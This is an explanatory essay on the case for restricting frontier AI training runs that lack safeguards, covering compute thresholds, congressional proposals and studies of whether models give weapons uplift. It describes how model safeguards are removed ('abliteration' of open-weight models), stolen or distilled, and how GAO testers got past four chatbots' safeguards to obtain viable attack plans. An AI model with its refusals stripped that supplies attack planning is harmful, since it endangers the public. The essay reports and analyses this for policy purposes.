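# Restricting frontier AI training runs that lack safeguards: the argument from computing power and cost

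## The argument and the terms it uses

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use safeguards: they train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor for misuse, and protect the model from theft. Since 2023, some members of the US Congress have worried that a person, group or state might train a highly capable model without safeguards and use it to engineer a weapon, most likely a biological one. Training at that level takes a lot of hardware and money (for example, 20,000 specialised chips running for about nine months), so lawmakers have proposed rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power or cost.

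The case for such rules has five premises:

1. A capable enough model without safeguards would materially help someone engineer a weapon.
2. Someone who trains or holds their own model can leave safeguards out, so the good practice of leading firms does not protect against them.
3. Training such a model takes so much hardware and money that few can do it.
4. A threshold of computing power or cost therefore picks out the developers who matter and spares the rest.
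5. Acting at training prevents harm that acting at release or use cannot.

The argument assumes that training a dangerous model is expensive, that safeguards are easy to leave out, and that a rule at release would work less well than a rule on training. The conclusion needs all three assumptions. If a small team could train a dangerous model cheaply, any threshold high enough to exempt small firms would also exempt that team. If leaving out safeguards were difficult, holding the leading firms to good practice would be enough. And if a rule at release worked just as well, there would be little reason to restrict training, which by itself hurts nobody.

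### What a training run is

A large language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts the next word. The prediction depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers the calculation multiplies by and adds. In *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the transcript of a July 2023 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the weights "adjustable parameters" and puts their number in the billions or trillions.

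At the start, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The computer takes a passage of real text, has the model guess each next word, measures how far off it was, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the guesses better. It repeats this over trillions of words. This whole computation is the training run, and it usually occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Any ability the model has in chemistry or virology comes from the data, since nobody writes that knowledge in by hand.

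Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do thousands of small calculations at once. Engineers first built them to draw images on screens, but people now use "GPU" loosely for any chip made for AI work.

One FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single calculation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run, and it grows with the number of weights and the amount of text. Several American proposals set their compute threshold, the amount above which a legal duty applies, at 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. Engineers rate chips and data centers in FLOP per second, which measures speed rather than total computation. S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill, covers a data center if its theoretical maximum is 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a center would perform 10^26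 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Chips in a real run fall well short of their maximum, so it would take perhaps two or three times as long.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told senators in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips per model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were getting about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these estimates imply six- to twentyfold growth a year. A count of FLOP reflects the number and speed of chips but not the efficiency of the algorithms, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year.

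### Where the safeguards go in

A training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Copying the file costs next to nothing, and running the model takes far less hardware than training it did. Whoever has the weights can also train them further. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who testified beside Amodei and Russell, contrasted the roughly $100 million it then took to train a large model with the "very cheap" tuning that could adapt it to a new purpose.

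Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the research organisation RAND who had earlier worked on technology policy at the White House, described how a model is developed and released to another Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). He said developers start with a large concentration of chips, use them for a training run that costs millions of dollars and would soon cost billions, and then release the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer access through a controlled internet interface, or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Alstott told the senators that once the weights are published, nobody can really stop them from spreading.

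A developer can add safeguards at each of these points. Before the run, it can leave dangerous material out of the training data. During the run, it can pause at checkpoints to test what the model has learned, which Amodei wanted the law to require. Models mostly learn to refuse requests after the run, in a shorter and cheaper round of training called fine-tuning. Anthropic uses a method it calls constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Amodei told the senators that the company had used it to make its models less likely to answer harmful questions about biology. Once the model is in service, the developer can use filters and systems that detect abusive users. At every stage, it can use ordinary computer security to protect the weights from theft.

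The model's capabilities do not come from these safeguards. Premise 2 rests on the fact that a developer who wants an unsafeguarded model can, in principle, do the expensive training and stop there. Safeguards applied while a model is in use also depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Amodei told the subcommittee that a company that runs its own model can monitor its use, alter the model, or cut off a user, but can do none of these things once it has released the weights.

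### How lawmakers have put the worry

The July 2023 hearing took place before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, four days after seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Amodei presented the results of six months' work with biosecurity experts. He testified that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that this scarcity helps keep people safe. He said AI systems at the time could fill in some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating the trend, he saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all of them within two or three years unless developers put guardrails in place. He told the senators to aim at 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024. He described the study only in outline in public and offered senators a private briefing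 on the rest, so the public record contains his conclusion but very little of the data behind it.

The argument starts from his next point, that even if Anthropic and other responsible developers dealt with the risk in their own models, others might not. Bad actors could build an AI system from scratch, steal one from a company's servers, or repurpose an open model once a powerful enough one existed. Only building from scratch requires the large training run that a threshold is meant to catch.

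Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair from Connecticut, thought the White House commitments were too vague and impossible to enforce. He wanted licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, independent testing, and an agency with real powers, "a cop on the AI beat". He compared AI development to a gold rush and did not expect anyone to agree to pause it.

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, in that order, and much of what he said was about the companies themselves. He called it "a huge, huge problem" that only a handful of firms and governments could control the technology, whereas defenders of a threshold think the small number of capable developers makes regulation feasible. On security, he asked mostly about where chips come from and how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply.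 The two senators nevertheless agreed on a licensing regime, and Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* dates their joint proposal to August 2023.

Alstott testified that September, and he went further than Amodei had. Existing models, in his account, could already help people outside any government conceive, design and carry out a biological attack that would cause a pandemic, and without safeguards the barriers would keep falling until one person could do it alone. He gave no test results for this in his written testimony. His recommendations were more exact:

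- Owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips would report them to the government, secure them, and check the identity of any customer running a very large computation.
- Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times more than anyone had then used, would have to protect them from theft and leaks.
- Independent assessors would examine those same models before, during and after training, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and could hold back a model they found insufficiently safe.

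Two of Alstott's six proposals were about synthetic genetic material rather than computing. They would have required companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to check their customers, and would have required screening for dangerous sequences. A weapon has to be physically made, so a government might intervene at that stage as well as at training.

In April 2024, the Office of Sen. Jack Reed (2024) published a letter that made the fullest early version of the argument from inside Congress. Reed, a Democrat, signed it with the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran and the independent Angus King. The letter considered only four "extreme risks", the development of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The senators feared that terrorists or hostile states might one day use advanced models to develop them. They acknowledged that a dedicated person could already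 find much of the information online, but they worried about a single tool that gathered it and let a non-expert ask questions in plain words.

The framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King would have covered a model only if its training exceeded 10^26 operations and it was either broadly capable or meant for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators expected this to catch "only the very largest and most advanced models", and wanted the computing threshold reviewed regularly. Romney told Roll Call that year that a law was unlikely soon because Congress moves "as slow as molasses". The four senators did turn the framework into a bill with Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have set up an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan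 Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Hassan's office.

The worry has continued since that bill. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies asked Congress for more safeguards against AI-aided bioweapons, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. The same week, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, opened a House hearing by warning that a foreign adversary could copy an American model, strip out its safeguards and release it to the world, according to the transcript by Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. In this version of the threat, the adversary does not need to build a model from scratch.

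On 8 October 2026, MeriTalk reported, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, opposed both doing nothing and a moratorium on AI development. He argued that a pause would be hard to enforce and that "China's not going to stop". He wanted Congress to address specific risks instead, including cybersecurity and bioterrorism. His position suggests that someone can accept the first premise without wanting to delay training runs.

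### What "restricting" can mean

People who favour "restricting" powerful AI may have any of five quite different things in mind, and some of them barely touch training.

The mildest restriction is a duty to report. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department about models trained on more than 10^26 operations. Reporting does not stop a training run, but it lets the government know that one is under way. President Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term, and the Associated Press, in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026), describes the safety pact he signed with the companies in September 2026 as voluntary. Lawmakers have since revived the idea in the FRONTIER Act, which, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented it, combines incident reporting with independent audits and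 puts most of the burden on the largest developers.

A law can also require the safeguards themselves. The 2024 framework would have required a developer to notify the government before starting a training run, build in protections against the four risks, and meet security standards to keep the weights from leaking. The developer would not have needed anyone's permission to train the model.

Under prior approval, a developer has to ask permission first, and it matters a good deal whether that permission is to train a model or to release it. The four senators wanted a tiered licence before release, so that a low-risk model might be released with open weights and a riskier one only to vetted customers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act, one of the newest bills, would also require approval before release. Neither proposal would require permission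 to begin training. Alstott's scheme comes closer to that, since his assessors would start work before the training run begins. IBM, which opposes licensing altogether, told reporters in 2024 that the courts should hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause.

An order to stop comes later still, after something has gone wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order certain systems to be slowed or shut down. One of the bill's tests is a training cost above $100 million in computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). People disagree about who should control a kill switch. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana would leave it with the companies and keep every government away from it, FOX 13 Seattle reported in *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026).

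The last kind of restriction is a ban, which may be temporary or narrow. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. R&D World reports that the letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, and that Anthropic itself urged leading laboratories in June 2026 to consider a coordinated pause. The Future of Life Institute has also proposed a much narrower ban on training models on the most dangerous "dual-use" research, meaning work that could serve both medicine and weapons. This would restrict the data used in a training run, but not the size of the run.

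## How a model without safeguards comes to exist, and who might want one

Premise 2 covers anyone who trains or holds their own model. Training a frontier model is a large industrial project, while holding one may require only a download. In his testimony, Amodei distinguished building a dangerous model from stealing one or repurposing an open one. Someone can also trick a model with strong safeguards into answering, and a developer can safeguard its own model poorly.

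Lawmakers tend to treat these cases as one. In June 2026, for example, Ogles warned of an adversary that copies an American model, strips out its safeguards and releases it. Copying might mean stealing the weights or training another model to imitate the original's answers. Removing the safeguards is a separate step, open to anyone who has the weights, and a release would give the result to people who had neither copied the model nor removed its safeguards. The cases involve different people, and a rule on training would affect each case differently.

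| How the model comes about | Who could do it | Would a rule on training apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone trains a model and never adds safeguards | A state, a large firm, a very well-funded start-up | Yes, if the developer is above the threshold and under the law's jurisdiction |
| Someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model | Almost anyone with some technical skill, including a terrorist group | Only to the original developer |
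| Someone steals the weights | Most easily a state; perhaps an insider or a criminal group | Only to the victim, through security duties |
| Someone tricks a safeguarded model into answering | Anyone with an account | To the developer, which already has safeguards |
| A developer offers a capable model with weak safeguards | A start-up or a large firm | Yes, if the rule sets a standard for safeguards |

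### Training a model and never adding safeguards

Every frontier model is more or less without safeguards between the main training run and the fine-tuning that teaches it to refuse. A model at that stage is awkward to use because it continues a text instead of answering a question, so its owner would want to teach it to follow instructions. The owner can do that without teaching it to refuse, so Premise 2 is right that leaving safeguards out takes no special skill.

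It is harder to say who would both want such a model and be able to train it. A large firm has the chips and staff, but it could lose customers or face lawsuits, and it has little to gain from selling a product that helps people build weapons. A state has more reason to want one, because its intelligence service may want help with cyberattacks that a model with safeguards would refuse to give, and it can keep the model to itself. A start-up with rich backers might leave safeguards out because its founders regard refusals as censorship, or to save time.

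Lawmakers talk most about terrorists, who seem the least likely of the four to train a model. A terrorist group wants answers about a weapon. If it can get those answers from somebody else's model, it has no reason to spend a fortune building its own.

The public record contains no documented case of a terrorist group, or any other malicious group outside government, trying to train its own large model from scratch. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no group has tried. August Pfluger, the Texas Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on counterterrorism and intelligence, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, to examine how AI had changed what extremists can do. In his letter, which the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published in March, he wrote that the challenges of countering such threats "are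 not well understood". A secret state programme would be even harder to detect from outside.

The limited evidence available suggests that people who want a model without safeguards turn to ready-made ones. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, forecast that within a year threat actors would run models on their own machines, where developers could no longer monitor them. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that works with the Department of Homeland Security, have since found that extremists are increasingly using "uncensored" models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

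A rule on training would apply to this case more directly than to any other, because the large training run creates the dangerous model. But an American statute would bind American firms and start-ups, which have the least interest in a weapon, and would not bind a foreign army. Defenders of the rule can reply that one reckless or fanatical project with enough money would be too many, and that an early duty to report would at least alert the government to it. That reply is fair, although the rule would be a precaution against a kind of project nobody has yet seen.

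### Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model

On 22 April 2026, NCITE showed members of Congress from both parties what these models do, at a closed session hosted by the House Committee on Homeland Security. Researchers Sam Hunter and Joel Elson led the session (Battafarano, *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks*). NCITE students and members of Congress typed in requests about attacks, explosives and other violence.

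The organisers described the models as "jailbroken", which can confuse readers because people often use the word for a hosted chatbot that a user has tricked. NCITE's more exact term was "abliterated", meaning that someone has deactivated the model's refusal mechanism. A user who can only send messages to a company's server cannot do that, so the models in the room were almost certainly open-weight, although the organisers concealed their names and revealed only that some were American and some foreign.

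NCITE gave reporters research in which users asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one for a plan to attack that summer's America 250 celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions, according to a Politico article that the House Committee on Homeland Security reprinted. At the session, Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said afterward that models without safeguards had answered even a question about making a nuclear bomb.

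Pfluger told reporters that what he had seen after a short time typing in questions was "very scary", and several members said the briefing had made regulating AI seem more urgent, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

The briefing is good evidence that models with their refusals disabled exist, are easy to obtain, and will attempt questions an ordinary model declines. It is poor evidence of how useful the answers are, because the public accounts mention no expert who checked them. An answer about making a nuclear bomb could be wrong, or could be available in any library. Because the models were unnamed, people who did not attend cannot tell how close to the frontier they were. Most of the session concerned bombings and mass shootings, which people have long carried out without AI, so it is only loosely relevant to the fear of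 engineered weapons.

It also doesn't support the idea of a malicious actor training a model in their own data center. Ogles told reporters that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access", which he rightly saw as a reason to worry. But if the tools are already available, someone else has done the training, and a limit on future runs would not remove them from circulation.

How dangerous models without safeguards are depends on how good open-weight models have become. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation into Chinese models. They reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer on a US trade blacklist, could build complete cyber exploits without human help. The committees cite an American developer's findings that it did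 so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model held back from general release as too dangerous five months before. They put the cost of stripping the Zhipu model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing.

The same report describes a case of actual harm, in which an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. According to the public accounts the committees drew on, the attacker used an open-source tool from China that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The attacker could use an existing model, and that matters more here than whether anyone had altered its safeguards.

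A threshold set for frontier training would not cover someone who strips safeguards from an existing model, because that person spends too little on computing. It could cover the model's original developer, and lawmakers could then attach conditions. *Guardrails Under Test*, a Homeland Security Newswire article on terrorist misuse, argues that developers should test how well a model's refusals resist removal before they publish its weights, since safeguards can probably be removed from every open-weight model and nobody can recall a published one. It also proposes duties for companies that run such models for customers. Both ideas concern release and use, and neither would give an American regulator power over Zhipu or DeepSeek in China.

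### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it. If the stolen version predates refusal training, the thief has no safeguards to remove.

In autumn 2026, Ro Khanna, the Silicon Valley congressman who is the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company that owns Grok. He asked them for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights illegally, and for an account of their defences. Alper reported the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna wrote that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click.

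The claim that a rival state might steal a model and the claim that a terrorist group might do so need different evidence. A state might steal one mainly to catch up commercially and militarily, and it could probably have trained a somewhat weaker model anyway. A terrorist group could not have, so theft would make a much bigger difference to what it could do. Theft would also be much harder for the group, which would have to get past the security of a very rich technology company and then find enough hardware to run the model.

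Khanna's letters ask for information and do not show that anyone has stolen a frontier model. Alper notes that there are few known cases of weight theft. In the spring, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks had sent similar questions to nine companies, including whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they would tell the government about a threat (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). At a House hearing that month, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told members that "we are not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decides to take them, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*. This is an expert's prediction, and it may well be correct.

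American companies have reported at length on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing 16 million exchanges out of Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The weights never leave the company's servers in distillation, though people call it stealing a model and it may feel like that commercially. The copier ends up with a new model and must decide what safeguards to give it. That decision worried the two House chairmen who opened the joint investigation. In a letter that appears in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, they warned of capabilities "repackaged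 without equivalent safeguards".

A rule on training cannot stop someone from stealing a model, but it can require the developer to guard against theft. Alstott's proposals and the four senators' 2024 framework both included duties to secure the weights. A compute threshold suits that purpose fairly well, because the models most worth stealing are the ones that cost the most to train. The risk of theft also favours acting early, because weights are worth stealing from the day the run produces them, which may be months before release. A licence that a developer needs only at release would come too late to protect them.

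### Tricking a safeguarded model

The GAO released the report on its tests, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, on 18 November 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had co-sponsored the 2024 bill, had requested it.

GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Investigators made up two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid meant to do economic damage, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. They ran the tests in spring 2026 without telling the companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* gives the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all consumer models at the time.

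Safeguards activated on all four platforms, but investigators got past them every time. Each platform yielded usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable" after doing its own research, visiting sites and consulting experts, who confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. The report withholds the prompts and does not identify which platform produced which plan.

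One of the attack plans gave a date that did not match the event it targeted, and other answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. Investigators also assembled the plans themselves, drawing on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators'.

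Anthropic raised the more serious objection, that GAO had not compared the platforms with ordinary tools such as web search and so could not measure uplift, the extra help a person gets from the model. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. It also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the four platforms.

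FedScoop reports that GAO discussed more than 300 prompts with one company, whose representatives described about a third of the responses as benign, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. OpenAI, which replayed the requests behind 325 responses, identified three responses that fell short of its policies. It found that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, refused the prompts behind those three. If three is the right count, GAO still got what it was looking for even though ChatGPT's safeguards failed in only about one in a hundred responses.

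The tests support the narrow finding that in spring 2026 a determined user could get help planning a conventional attack from each of four leading American chatbots, despite their safeguards. They are not evidence about biological weapons, which GAO did not test, or about anyone training a model. They do cast doubt on premise 2, because GAO found shortcomings in the leading firms' own products, where the premise assumes the firms' good practice is adequate and treats other developers' models as the concern. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) had warned a year earlier that no current system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

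Still, the difference between a tricked chatbot and one stripped of its safeguards matters for policy, because the company still runs the tricked one. One of the four companies suspended an investigator's account, though only after the testing had ended, and all four told GAO that they had since improved their products. No company can cut off a person who runs an abliterated model on a home computer.

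All four companies train frontier models and already had safeguards, so a rule on training would add little here unless it also set a standard for how well safeguards have to work. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has called for stronger safeguards before release, regular updates and reports of illegal activity to the police, none of which requires a limit on training.

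### A developer with weak safeguards

The last case can arise without malice, when a company trains or adapts a capable model, puts little effort into its safeguards, and offers it to the public.

Companies already differ widely in how much effort they put into safeguards. In November and December 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as users planning school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. Across all the chatbots it tested, about 75 percent of responses gave "actionable assistance", according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Meta AI helped in 97 percent of its responses and Perplexity in 100 percent, while Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent. Such large gaps between chatbots tested at the same time suggest that much depends on what a company chooses to do. But even the best performer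 was not safe, as GAO got past Claude's safeguards a few months later.

In a second test, a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, almost a third of model responses gave meaningful help to someone preparing a terrorist act. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so we can't infer much about whether models improved from the gap between 75 percent and a third. Developers mostly measure safety in private, by their own standards, and need not publish the results, as the Homeland Security Newswire article on the pilot points out. Much of the public evidence therefore has to come from outside testers. In August 2026, Khanna complained that the main federal one, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had no permanent leader, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises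 Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

A careless developer is a more promising target for regulation than a malicious one. It has an office and a bank account, wants to stay in business, and will probably do what an inspector tells it to. If its model is above the compute threshold, a law that sets a standard for safeguards could change its behaviour, whether the standard applies before training or before release. But a start-up that builds a chatbot on a rented or downloaded model may have done almost no training of its own, so a rule that counts training compute would miss it, however poor its safeguards were.

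## Whether a capable model helps someone engineer a weapon

How much these routes matter depends on premise 1, that a capable enough model without safeguards would materially help someone engineer a weapon. NCITE's demonstration for members of Congress could not test that premise, and researchers have only recently begun to test it properly.

### What uplift means

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, defines uplift as how much a model increases a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out a high-consequence attack, beyond what public tools alone would allow. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Measuring it requires two groups, one with the model and one with only the internet. The uplift is the difference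 between their success rates, or the ratio. If 10% of people succeed with a search engine and 15% succeed when they also have a model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

The ratio can mislead when success is very rare to begin with, because a one-in-a-million chance multiplied by 1.5 is still tiny.

Testers have to compare a model with web search and textbooks because it learned most of what it knows about pathogens from published writing, which an attacker can also read. Without a comparison group, they credit the model with everything in its answer, including what an attacker could find on the first page of search results. Anthropic raised this objection to the GAO tests, and it applies to any demonstration that shows only that a chatbot produced something alarming.

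The test also needs a version of the model that does not refuse. An ordinary chatbot might score badly because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to share it, and premise 1 is about a model that refuses nothing. Developers therefore keep a "helpful-only" version for testing. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report published with the model in September 2026, Anthropic explained that refusals had lowered the scores on several weapons tests, so it took some scores from an earlier helpful-only version. Even that version occasionally refused. Outside researchers seldom get access to a helpful-only version, so their results may understate what a model could do without safeguards.

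People who argue about AI and weapons often run together three claims that need different evidence:

1. The model knows relevant facts, including some that are hard to find.
2. The model helps a novice do practical work that the novice could not otherwise have done.
3. The model helps an expert do something new, such as design a weapon that nobody has made before.

A model could pass every virology exam and still be no use to a beginner in the lab, yet save a trained scientist months. A lawmaker worried about a lone terrorist is relying on the claim that models help novices, whereas one worried about a hostile state's laboratories should care more about whether they help experts. For a state, the model's help should also be compared with that of a specialist it could try to hire.

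### What models know

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several biosecurity groups ran an early test of a model with its safeguards removed (*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, 2023). They recruited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play bioterrorists who were open about their aims. Each participant questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest open-weight model. One was Meta's standard chat version, and the other, nicknamed "Spicy", had been trained further so that it stopped refusing. Participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which the researchers chose partly because most people now have some immunity to it.

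The altered model almost always tried to help, while the standard one almost always refused. No participant gathered all the necessary information, though one came very close. The researchers, who had already worked out the answers, could get all of it from the altered model in under an hour.

Gopal and colleagues let participants search the web but had no group that used only the internet, so they measured the effect of removing safeguards and not uplift, the help a model gives beyond the internet alone. Their cost figures remain more relevant than the model they tested. They estimated that the computing to train Llama-2-70B cost roughly $5 million and that removing its refusals cost $200.

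By 2025 the leading models had become far more knowledgeable. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025) covers the practical problems that come up when an experiment goes wrong. For each question, test-takers must pick out every correct statement from a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and could use any resource except a language model or a colleague.

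That result more or less settles the claim about knowledge, at least for virology, but little else. Experts wrote the questions in the field's vocabulary, and a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which question to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

### Help with planning and computer work

In the first controlled study of attack planning, RAND, where Alstott works, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues report that experts found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans. The experiment did not support Alstott's testimony that existing models could help with such an attack, although with only 15 teams it could easily have missed a modest effect.

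Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In its small trials, novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model did notably better. Gupta and colleagues list the improvement as a factor of 2.53. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out the level of uplift that calls for its stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, and that it released the model with those protections in place. It was sensible for a company to act on a suspicion it could not dismiss, but that suspicion gives a legislator less to go on than a confirmed finding would.

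Zhang and colleagues later ran a larger test with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology. They worked on eight computer-based problem sets, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without language models, while 47 people with technical training and programming experience each worked either with or without them throughout. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices using a model beat experts using only the internet.

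The models working alone often did even better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices sometimes overruled good advice or asked poor questions. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, even though the models were commercial products with safeguards.

The Amazon study suggests the opposite. Gupta and colleagues recruited people with a little relevant education, typically at least one college course but no degree in the subject, and assigned each of them a realistic attacker's life story and motives. The participants wrote plans for attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used only a search engine, some used a model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which tools each participant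 had used.

The graders sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as highly as an expert teacher's. But the team confirmed material uplift, meaning a statistically significant improvement large enough to matter, only for radiological weapons and not for biological ones.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to difficult questions, where one good reply from a model is enough to earn the point. The Amazon team judged whole plans, where a single bad step can make the whole plan fail, and it tested different models. A person may well get four times as many questions right and still produce a plan that would fail.

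### Help at the laboratory bench

The best evidence on practical laboratory work comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* and call it the largest and longest of its kind. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. For eight weeks, the participants spent four hours a day in a laboratory trying to complete five tasks. Together the tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though nobody handled anything dangerous.

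A computer program randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. The models ran without the developers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who scored the results did not know who had used a model.

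The trial's main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with access to models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half.

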